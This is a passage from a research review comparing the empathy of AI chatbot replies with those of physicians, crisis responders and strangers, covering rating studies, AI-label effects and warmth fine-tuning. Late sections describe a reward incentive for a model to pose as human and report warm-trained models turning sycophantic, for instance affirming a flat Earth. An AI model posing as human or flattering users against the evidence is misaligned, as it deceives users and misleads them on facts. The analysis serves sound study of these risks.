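The review pooled 13 studies, including one of the dermatology studies. Because the studies used different scales, the review converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The pooled difference was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20.

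If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread, this figure gives the probability that a random AI reply outscores a random human one:

P(AI reply scores higher) = Φ(0.87/√2) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The human reply would score higher the other 27% of the time.

The difference varied widely between studies, from −0.99 in one of the dermatology studies to 2.08 in a study of patients' complaints. Chance explains little of this variation (I² = 97%). The nine studies of GPT-4 averaged 1.03, with a between-study variance of 0.19. If the true differences are normally distributed, the difference in a new study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.1. The pooled average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

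Some of the variation may come from the setting. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. The humans won by 0.99 in one of these, the dermatology study, and the AI won by 0.48 in the other, well below the average. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but these results fit the suspicion that forum volunteers are easy to outscore.

The choice of scale may matter too. The one study with a validated measure, a ten-item questionnaire that patients normally fill in after a consultation, found a difference of just 0.15. But unlike the other studies, it compared replies to only four questions and its raters had multiple sclerosis, so the questionnaire may not explain the small difference.

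Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and found a pooled difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) across four of them. Three of those four were also in the earlier pool, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The fourth compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists and found almost no difference in empathy (3.98 against 3.95).

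### The reply and the name on it

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested how much of ChatGPT's advantage comes from the text and how much depends on who readers think wrote it. They reused 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions, with the physician's and ChatGPT's replies to each. Each participant, recruited online in the United States, read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the actual author. The table shows the mean empathy ratings from the 1,454 people in the final sample.

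| Who really wrote the reply | Participants believed it was a physician | Participants believed it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians', whichever label they carried. Believing that a physician had written a reply added about 0.3 points, regardless of who wrote it. Experiments outside medicine also find that an AI label lowers ratings, but here the text affected ratings more than the label did. Even when both were labelled correctly, ChatGPT's replies scored higher than the physicians', 3.30 to 2.58.

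Participants also rated quality, trust, liking and overall goodness, and all four followed the same pattern as empathy. As with the SENSE-7 ratings, participants may have been reporting a general impression of the reply.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In a separate comparison, Ruben and colleagues report averages of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, a smaller gap than any in the table. They recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed an attention check, remembered the supposed author and could summarise the question. This left 978 people who believed the author was a physician and 476 who believed it was a chatbot. If people given one label failed the checks more often, the two groups may no longer be comparable, which is a problem mainly for the estimate of the label's effect.

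The effect of the label matters for other studies too, because raters can guess the source even when it is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), where physicians outperformed ChatGPT at real-world counselling about medicines, three evaluators tried to identify 70 AI replies. One recognised 69 and the other two recognised all 70. If raters elsewhere guess as accurately and mark AI down for it, the studies that favour AI understate how good raters find its wording. Raters enthusiastic about AI could bias the results the other way.

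### What ChatGPT wrote that the physicians didn't

Ruben and colleagues also had 11 trained students code the replies for 13 features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The students did not know the study's aims or that any reply came from a chatbot. The table shows some of their averages, with each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the last column.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Difference (d) |
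|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

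The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed. They differed much less in validation and reassurance, which people might think of first as signs of empathy. Much of the apparent gap in empathy may therefore exist because volunteers have less time to reply than a chatbot does.

The researchers combined the features into a few broader components and used them to predict participants' empathy ratings. The components explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's replies resemble one another, as expected from Gueorguieva and colleagues' template, so differences in wording can explain less of the variation in ratings.

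An example in the paper shows why such features can't stand in for empathic accuracy. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that people whose condition goes untreated in infancy live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested a mental health professional, but didn't mention that figure. The physician explained that the figure was for people who never get treated, and wrote "YOU are not a statistic". This physician wrote much more than most on the forum, so the reply isn't typical, but a count of validating phrases would miss that it addressed the specific reason for the patient's fear.

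### Oncologists and patients disagree

In most of these studies, at least some of the raters are health professionals. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, used patients as well. Seventeen oncologists in China supplied 4,257 records of written consultations with people who had cancer. The patient wanted something explained, such as a scan result, in 2,364 of them and help with a medical decision in the other 1,893. GPT-4 answered the patients' messages, and three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated its replies and the original ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy, the top two of five levels.

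| Panel and type of message | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, explanations | 6% | 76% |
| Oncologists, decisions | 30% | 47% |
| Patients, explanations | 62% | 57% |
| Patients, decisions | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists saw more empathy in GPT-4's replies to both types of message. On decisions, the patients strongly disagreed with them. On explanations, the patients gave the physicians more top ratings but also more bad ones, so Bai and colleagues overstate the result when they say that patients consistently favoured physicians. Training a model on the oncologists' ratings would have rewarded many replies that the patients found cold.

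Patients also thought GPT-4's replies about decisions were less complete and less trustworthy. They rated 93% of the physicians' replies as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. But the oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of the physicians' to be fully accurate, so medical errors can't explain most of the gap in trust.

A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 had less information about the people it was answering. Many patients already had a relationship with their oncologist and left out things the oncologist knew. A patient who reported nausea might not mention chemotherapy, and GPT-4 might then suggest a change of diet. GPT-4 also wasn't shown the oncologists' side of the conversation and couldn't ask questions. Bai and colleagues suggest that its long replies confused patients by making the main point hard to find. The comparison was unfair to GPT-4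 in roughly the way that Ayers and colleagues' comparison was unfair to physicians.

The patient panel also has limits. Its 20 members judged replies to other people's messages, and each assessed about a tenth of the records, so thousands of ratings reflect the tastes of very few people. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference among people with cancer, who rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than physicians'. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (2025), survivors of breast and prostate cancer said that chatbots' lack of empathy was a major concern, though several did not want empathy from a chatbot at all. Patients' judgements seem to depend on what they want from the reply and how much the responder knows about them.

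### Doctors with the same instructions

In the forum studies, researchers could not control how hard the physicians tried. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) gave doctors and a chatbot more similar tasks in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. The team wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, each with five questions from the patient or family. Experienced intensive care doctors wrote some replies alone, with instructions to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 wrote others from a prompt that also stressed empathy, and different doctors revised GPT-5's drafts to produce a third kind of reply. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care then rated all the replies without knowing how each was written.

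| Median score or length | Doctor alone | GPT-5 alone | Doctor revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, health professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, other raters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Length in Japanese characters | 336 | 234 | 499 |

The revised drafts scored higher on every measure than replies from GPT-5 alone or doctors alone. The main analysis found no significant difference between GPT-5's replies and the doctors', although in a second analysis, raters from outside health care rated GPT-5's replies slightly higher for empathy. The study had too few raters to show that the two were equal. But it suggests that the chatbots' large advantage in the forum studies can disappear when doctors are told to be empathetic and the chatbot's replies aren't longer than theirs.

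Adjusting for length barely changed the results, so length doesn't explain the success of the revised drafts. But Kokita and colleagues can't say what does. Only seven doctors wrote or revised the replies, and those who revised may have been better writers. The study also didn't test having one doctor revise another's draft, so the improvement might come from having two attempts at a reply rather than anything specific to AI.

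The raters agreed only loosely. The intraclass correlation for empathy was about 0.28, meaning differences between the replies accounted for about 28% of the variation in individual ratings. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026) tested newer models and reported a figure of 0.109 for a single clinician's ratings and 0.379 for the average of five clinicians' ratings. An average over many ratings can still reveal a difference between doctors and chatbots, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, and one person's rating would be a noisy measure.

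### Newer models, the same forum

Most studies in the two reviews tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, returned to r/AskDocs to test GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took the 50 most recent health questions in June 2025 and the most popular reply to each from a user the forum labelled a physician. Four medical practitioners judged every reply in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy.

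The physicians' replies did worse than the AI replies in every area except the use of references. Gemini's replies met the standard for empathy in over 90% of judgements, and GPT-5's did so significantly less often. So the forum result still holds for newer models, but the forum's problems also affect this comparison. Cornelisse and colleagues say they did not mean the physicians' replies to be a benchmark of how physicians perform.

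Newer models do not always express more empathy. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (2026) compared replies from eight models but included no human replies. Psychiatrists gave high empathy scores to 54.2% of the replies from Gemini 3.0 Pro, 14.6% of those from GPT-5.2 and 8.3% of those from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ratings from a user's perspective differed from the psychiatrists' ratings. How much empathy a model expresses probably depends a good deal on how its developers trained and instructed it.

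### What outside raters can't tell us

These studies measure expressed empathy, usually in a single written exchange. In all 15 studies in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, the raters were observers who had neither asked the questions nor answered them. Some had the same illness as the person who asked, which may help them imagine that person's situation, but they weren't waiting for the answer themselves. Barrett-Lennard's evidence about therapists is a reason for caution, because judges' ratings often had little to do with how understood the clients felt. The review concludes that written AI replies are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, but this follows only if the empathy that protects patients is the kind that observers see in the text.

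A single exchange also gives a chatbot little chance to misunderstand someone and persist in the misunderstanding. In the study of gastroenterologists that Richter and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT matched the doctors overall but scored lower for empathy in excerpts from longer conversations. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT missed emotional cues that emerged over several messages.

Empathy ratings also don't measure whether a reply is useful or safe. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but the raters found the physicians' replies more useful and preferred them more often. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) took 100 questions from a German website and had GPT-4 answer as if it were a physician. Patients rated its replies as far more empathetic than the human experts' (4.18 against 2.70). Physicians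 considered a few of GPT-4's replies potentially harmful, and the patients did not notice which ones, which is a reason not to treat patients' ratings as a check on safety. GPT-4 still made fewer harmful suggestions than the experts did, so this finding is no reason to prefer the experts.

Almost none of this research tracks what happened to patients. Richter and colleagues found no randomised trials. The other review found one, in which a chatbot and nurses worked together at a hospital's outpatient reception, but even in that trial observers rated empathy from transcripts.

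Two of Ayers and colleagues' examples show why follow-up matters. ChatGPT told someone who had swallowed a toothpick that, without symptoms, it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through, and raters gave the reply 4.33 for empathy. It told someone with pain, swelling and a little blood after using the toilet that these symptoms weren't normal and needed an examination, and raters gave that reply 2.00 for empathy. Two cases can't show that raters generally reward reassurance over good advice. Nobody knows whether the first person came to any harm or whether the second saw a doctor.

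## What recipients report, and how an AI label changes it

The people who asked about the toothpick and the bleeding never rated ChatGPT's answers, so nobody knows whether they felt understood. Other researchers have asked recipients directly. Some also varied what recipients believed about the author, to find out how much of felt empathy comes from the words alone.

### A stranger or Bing Chat

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people recruited online to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person later received one reply, written either by another participant who had been instructed to make them feel understood or by Microsoft's Bing Chat at a similar length. Yin and colleagues told some recipients that a person had written their reply and others that Bing Chat had, regardless of who actually had. The averages below, on scales from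 1 to 7, come from cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that works through the study's public data on 455 recipients.

| What recipients rated | Bing Chat wrote it | A person wrote it | Labelled as Bing Chat | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
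| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard, by 0.49 standard deviations, and the drop was about the same whether the chatbot or a human had written it. Wakslak told USC (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". Correctly labelled chatbot replies therefore made people feel about as heard as correctly labelled human ones.

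The label also lowered ratings of how accurately the reply captured what the recipient had said, by about 0.3 points. The label can't make the reply less accurate, so this drop looks like prejudice. The sense of connection fell about three times as much, but the label is relevant there, because a recipient may reasonably feel less connected to a machine than to a person.

Yin and colleagues had a better check on accuracy because they compared guesses with the speakers' own ratings of how strongly they felt each of six emotions. Bing Chat guessed these ratings more accurately than the human writers did. This test doesn't rely on the recipient's opinion of the responder, but it measures only a narrow part of empathic accuracy, since a responder can guess that someone is very sad without grasping why. The human writers were also untrained strangers, and a friend might have guessed better.

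### The same words under another name

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues used a language model to write every reply and varied only whether recipients thought a person or an AI had written it. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that, across nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people rated the supposedly human replies as more supportive and emotionally satisfying. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and models.

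ScienceBlog reports that the penalty was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and mostly disappeared for replies that offered only cognitive understanding. Recipients seem to have accepted that a machine could understand their situation, but discounted its claims to feel something about it.

Among recipients who thought a person had written their reply, those who suspected more AI editing rated it as less empathetic. This is a correlation, and the suspicion may have arisen because the reply felt hollow. In an experiment reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labelled medical advice as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with AI. The 1,050 participants rated "human" advice as more empathetic than "AI" advice (d = 0.27) and "human + AI" advice (d = 0.26), so labelling the advice as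 partly AI-written lowered ratings about as much as labelling it as entirely AI-written.

Part of the penalty for an AI label may arise because recipients don't know the sender. In *The illusion of empathy: evaluating AI-generated outputs in moments that matter*, participants rated a message's authenticity before and after learning who had supposedly sent it. The average fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the sender was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was an unknown person, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole penalty, however, because recipients in the experiments by Yin, Rubin and their colleagues preferred the "human" authors to an AI, even though those authors were strangers too.

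### Trained crisis responders

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) set GPT-4 a harder test than comparison with strangers recruited online. It compared GPT-4's replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences with replies from five volunteers trained to answer calls at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto. As in the physician studies, outside readers rated the replies.

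In the main comparison with the crisis responders, 247 people read pairs of replies and rated the compassion in each from 1 to 5. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher when raters did not know who wrote each reply and 0.38 points higher when they did. Raters judged GPT-4's reply better in 74% of pairs without labels and 62% with them. In a further experiment, 58 people saw labels on every reply and still rated GPT-4's as more compassionate, 3.91 to 3.41.

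The labels roughly halved GPT-4's lead, but raters saw both replies together, so they may have raised the human reply's score as well as lowered the AI reply's. The comparison is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Crisis responders normally work by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear a caller's voice. Raters scored their written replies no higher for compassion than those of the best of ten people recruited online, so their training may not have helped them much with this task.

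### A smaller penalty in 2026

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) doubted that the label matters so much. They took 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a possible break-up. Each participant read five pieces, all carrying the same label. They rated each piece from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on three kinds of empathy: how far the author seemed to detect the friend's emotions (cognitive), to have similar emotions or experiences (emotional) and to want to engage empathetically (motivational).

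In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality (d = 0.41), cognitive empathy (d = 0.50) and motivational empathy (d = 0.34). The authors found no significant difference in emotional empathy and no significant effect of the label on any measure. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page. GPT-4's advice kept its advantages, but the AI label now lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21).

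Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited, but the results of their first experiment look more like a small penalty for the AI label than no penalty. The average score was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons (two kinds of text on four measures), though they counted a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.01. They also excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions, which suggests that many people barely noticed the label.

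The penalty may also have been small because Festor and colleagues used the advice that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had written its share under instructions to seem human. The raters were imagining someone else's break-up and didn't need comfort themselves. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may also have grown used to AI writing. That is possible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show a change over time.

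Participants in the second experiment who believed that an AI had written the advice gave the AI an average of 3.08 out of 5 for seeming to have similar emotions or experiences, so on average they neither accepted nor rejected the idea. Perhaps they were describing how the text sounded, since the question used the word "seems".

### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's reply

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose the source of each reply, whereas the experiments above assigned it. In the first three of four studies, participants read descriptions of events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and imagined that each had happened to them. For each event, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", received a reply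 that really came from that source, and rated it.

In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose who or what would reply to each. Several hours later they received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. The last two columns of the table show how much higher AI replies scored than human ones on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Situations | Authors of the human replies | Share of choices that were human | AI's lead: empathy | AI's lead: feeling heard |
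|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined score) | Included in combined score |
| 196 students | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 195 students | 16 imagined, half of them happy | Selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 148 adults online | 6 of their own | A different stranger for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

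Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was reliable but modest, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. There was no penalty for either choice, so some people may have alternated out of curiosity. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, however, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

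People rated only replies they had chosen to receive, so someone who always chose humans never rated an AI reply. This is a weakness that the assigned experiments avoid. In the fourth study, the comparison uses only the 119 people who rated one reply from each source, which leaves out those most averse to AI.

Perry's proposed explanation for the choices is that people value empathy because it takes effort. Participants rated replies as more empathetic when they saw more effort in them. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an extra 1.00 points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But participants in every study thought the AI had put in more effort, so if they were simply looking for effort, they should have chosen the AI. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have rated effort as if the AI were human, judging how much work such a reply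 would have taken a person. When they made their choice, they had not yet seen a reply and knew only its source, and they may have known that writing takes a machine no effort.

Another possible explanation is a general aversion to algorithms, since people also avoid AI advice on dating and moral dilemmas. Cameron adds in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people may accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them. That seems true of friends, but it can't directly explain these choices because the human authors were anonymous. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain them either, since frequent users were no more willing to choose it. Wenger thinks AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, which the experiments didn't test because they always offered one.

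People can choose a human source and still rate the AI's replies higher without contradicting themselves, just as a parent can prefer their child's drawing to a better one from a shop. But a developer who optimises ratings collected after the reply will miss whatever made people choose the human.

### What users mean by empathy

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, asked 21 American chatbot users what they meant by the word. Between them, the participants described three inner processes and two outward acts:

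- *understanding*, or accurately representing what another person thinks, feels and is going through;
- *resonating*, or having feelings that match theirs;
- *caring*, or being genuinely concerned about them;
- *expressing*, through words and tone that show support without judgement;
- *helping*, through practical advice or by challenging the person's opinions when appropriate.

Almost all of these users regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and most thought a chatbot could not resonate or care. They still credited chatbots with understanding, expressing and helping. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label matters less when a reply offers only understanding. It also supports the repaired definition of empathy, under which informed users judge whether a system understood them, because these users could make that judgement without believing the system had feelings.

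The list is hard to reduce to a single score because some participants valued a chatbot that listened without rushing to solutions, while others counted practical advice as empathy. Participants inferred understanding from signs such as a remembered detail or a perceptive follow-up question, and a model could learn to produce those signs without understanding the user. The study also recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about those who never have.

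The wording of the question can change which part of empathy people rate. In *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024), people discussed a news article with a chatbot or another person and then rated whether their partner had "genuine empathy". Across 155 conversations, they rated chatbots lower than humans for empathy but higher for conversation quality. The word "genuine" may have reminded them of the inner states that a chatbot lacks, especially as each of its messages was visibly marked as coming from a bot. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also found less empathy in the chatbots' side of the transcripts without being told which side was which. The chatbots were older models instructed to write no more than two sentences at a time.

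### Why the replies sound alike

Bing Chat begins eight of the ten replies that cjleelab prints from Yin and colleagues' data with the remark that this "sounds like a very" difficult, stressful or similarly trying situation. In seven, it tells the recipient that they "deserve" something, such as happiness, peace or better treatment. One of the recipients was deciding whether to send a son to live with his father, and another had a colleague who wouldn't clear out a lottery machine. Each recipient saw only one reply, so none could notice the repeated wording.

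Gueorguieva and colleagues measured this kind of repetition. They coded 3,265 empathetic replies from six models and 1,290 from people for ten tactics, including paraphrasing and validating feelings. They found a template, or recurring sequence of tactics, that matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a sample they had not used to find it. Where the template matched, it accounted for 81–92% of the reply. People's replies were more varied. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps explain why readers rate AI replies so highly.

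Two replies can share a template and still differ in content. A good paraphrase of someone's account of their divorce differs from a good paraphrase of someone's account of losing their job, even if a validating sentence follows each. The template is a problem when it replaces attention to the particular person, and counting tactics can't show when that happens.

A reward that scores each reply separately also can't reveal whether a model answers everybody in the same way. Training maximises the average of these scores, which doesn't compare replies with one another, so similar answers don't lower the average as long as each person likes the one they get.

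Such a reward can also favour vagueness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe, general reply is always rated 4.6 out of 5, while a specific reply is rated 4.8 if the model has interpreted the person correctly and 3.0 if it hasn't. The specific reply scores higher on average only if the model is right more than about 89% of the time, since 0.89 × 4.8 + 0.11 × 3.0 ≈ 4.6. A model that was right four times out of five would therefore score higher by always giving the general reply. If users rated a month of conversations instead, they might notice the repetition and mark it down.

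### The reward for hiding the source

The label experiments create a different problem for training on raw scores. Let *r* be the rating a reply would get if the recipient knew that a machine wrote it, and Δ the extra points it would get if the recipient believed that a person had. If the recipient believes in a human author with probability *q*, then

expected rating = *r* + *q*Δ.

Anything that raises *q* raises the score, even if the reply fits the person no better. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, presenting a reply as human rather than AI raised ratings of feeling heard by 0.68 points (Δ), more than the 0.57 points by which Bing Chat's replies outscored those of human strangers. In Ruben and colleagues' crossed design, the highest-rated combination was a chatbot's text attributed to a physician.

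A model could raise *q* by claiming or hinting that it is a person, for example with "I went through this with my own father". A company could give the chatbot a human name, or send its replies under the name of an employee. If Reis and colleagues are right that partial AI involvement lowers ratings as much as full involvement, a clinic whose doctors edit AI drafts would gain nothing in empathy ratings by telling patients about the doctors' part. Where the reward comes from a simulated user, developers may mislead it unintentionally, since it may react as if to a person if its instructions don't mention that it is talking to a machine.

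None of these experiments trained a model, so they show that an incentive exists but not that models act on it. The size of the incentive is also uncertain. Festor and colleagues found a much smaller Δ, and USC reports a weaker penalty among people who feel positively about AI. The incentive disappears when *q* is fixed at zero, which suggests that developers could remove it by collecting scores only from people who know they are rating a machine.

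Users who know that a reply came from an AI may give it a lower score, but training depends on the differences between replies. If knowing this lowers every score by the same amount *c*, then (*r*_A − *c*) − (*r*_B − *c*) = *r*_A − *r*_B, and the model learns the same thing as before. Tagesson and Stenseke point out that some people's dislike of psychologists keeps them from useful therapy without making the therapy any less valuable. Dislike of AI could also lower every score equally without changing which reply scores higher, in which case this prejudice would not make informed ratings less useful for training.

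If an AI label lowers some replies' scores more than others, training on scores from raters who know the source would change what the model learns, probably for the better. For example, when raters think a person wrote the replies, one that claims to share a user's heartbreak might score 6.2 out of 7, and one that correctly identifies what the user is afraid of might score 6.0. If knowing the source lowers the first score by a full point and the second by 0.2, informed raters will prefer the second reply, 5.8 to 5.2. These numbers are invented, but Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern. Training on informed ratings would therefore push a model away from claiming to feel and towards showing that it understands.

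However, telling users once that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. One of Cao and colleagues' participants said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, because it is more comforting. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment in which introducing the chatbot as human increased disclosure even when participants knew that it wasn't. So *q* may not be the right measure of blurring. A model could still gain from informed users by making them briefly forget that it is a machine, and a developer would have to test for that separately, for instance by reminding a random half of them just before they give their ratings.

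Informed ratings also come only from people willing to talk to a machine. The participants who kept choosing the human deck would contribute few ratings, so a developer relying on those ratings would overestimate how welcome the chatbot's empathy is.

The remedy doesn't apply to people who receive AI-written messages from someone else. Cameron suggests that a person too tired to write another condolence message might use AI as a guide. The sender knows about the AI and can rate its draft, but the bereaved friend who reads the message may not know and doesn't rate it. Perry warns in Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* that as people come to assume every message is AI-generated, messages may begin to lose their perceived sincerity. That would also harm people who had written their condolences themselves.

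## Experiments that train models to sound warmer

Ratings can show which replies people like, but not how learning to write them changes a model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual mistakes and became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users against the evidence. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attributed much of the harm to the training data instead.

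### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness. They expected warmer models to be less accurate because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting others, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT refused, and sampled equally from each to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer, for example by adding empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping its exact meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the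 rewritten messages against the originals.

They used these replies for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They tracked warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a reply was after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

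Both versions answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model or said how much depended on the answer. They asked each wording with and without a false belief stated by the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

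### More mistakes, especially for sad users

Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, estimated with a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and models. The table shows how the gap in error rate between warm and original models changed with what the user added to the prompt.

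| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship to the model | 6.55 |
| Deference to the model in particular | 5.24 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 points of the 11-point increase when the user stated a false belief.

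In one of the study's illustrations, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and that they are right. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives a subtler example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the original model says he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invites the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and says declassified documents support the escape. The user hasn't expressed an emotion or a belief, so the warm model's answer isn't a way of sparing their feelings.

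### How 7 points relates to "10 to 30"

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and Oxford's summary repeats this. They don't explain how that range fits with an average increase of 7.43 points, but their statistical model helps to narrow the possible interpretations.

The model estimates that warm training multiplies the odds of an error by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. If the original error rate is *p*, the new one is therefore

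p′ = 1.53p / (1 − p + 1.53p).

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The average effect would raise a rate of 4% to 6% and a rate of 35% to 45%, and would raise no rate by more than about 10.6 points. The upper part of the range must therefore come from particular models and messages with much stronger effects. The study's charts support this, with GPT-4o's increases staying below 10 points whatever the user adds and Qwen-32b's reaching 20 points or more in the worst cases. So 7.43 points is the better estimate for a plain question, and the range describes the bad cases.

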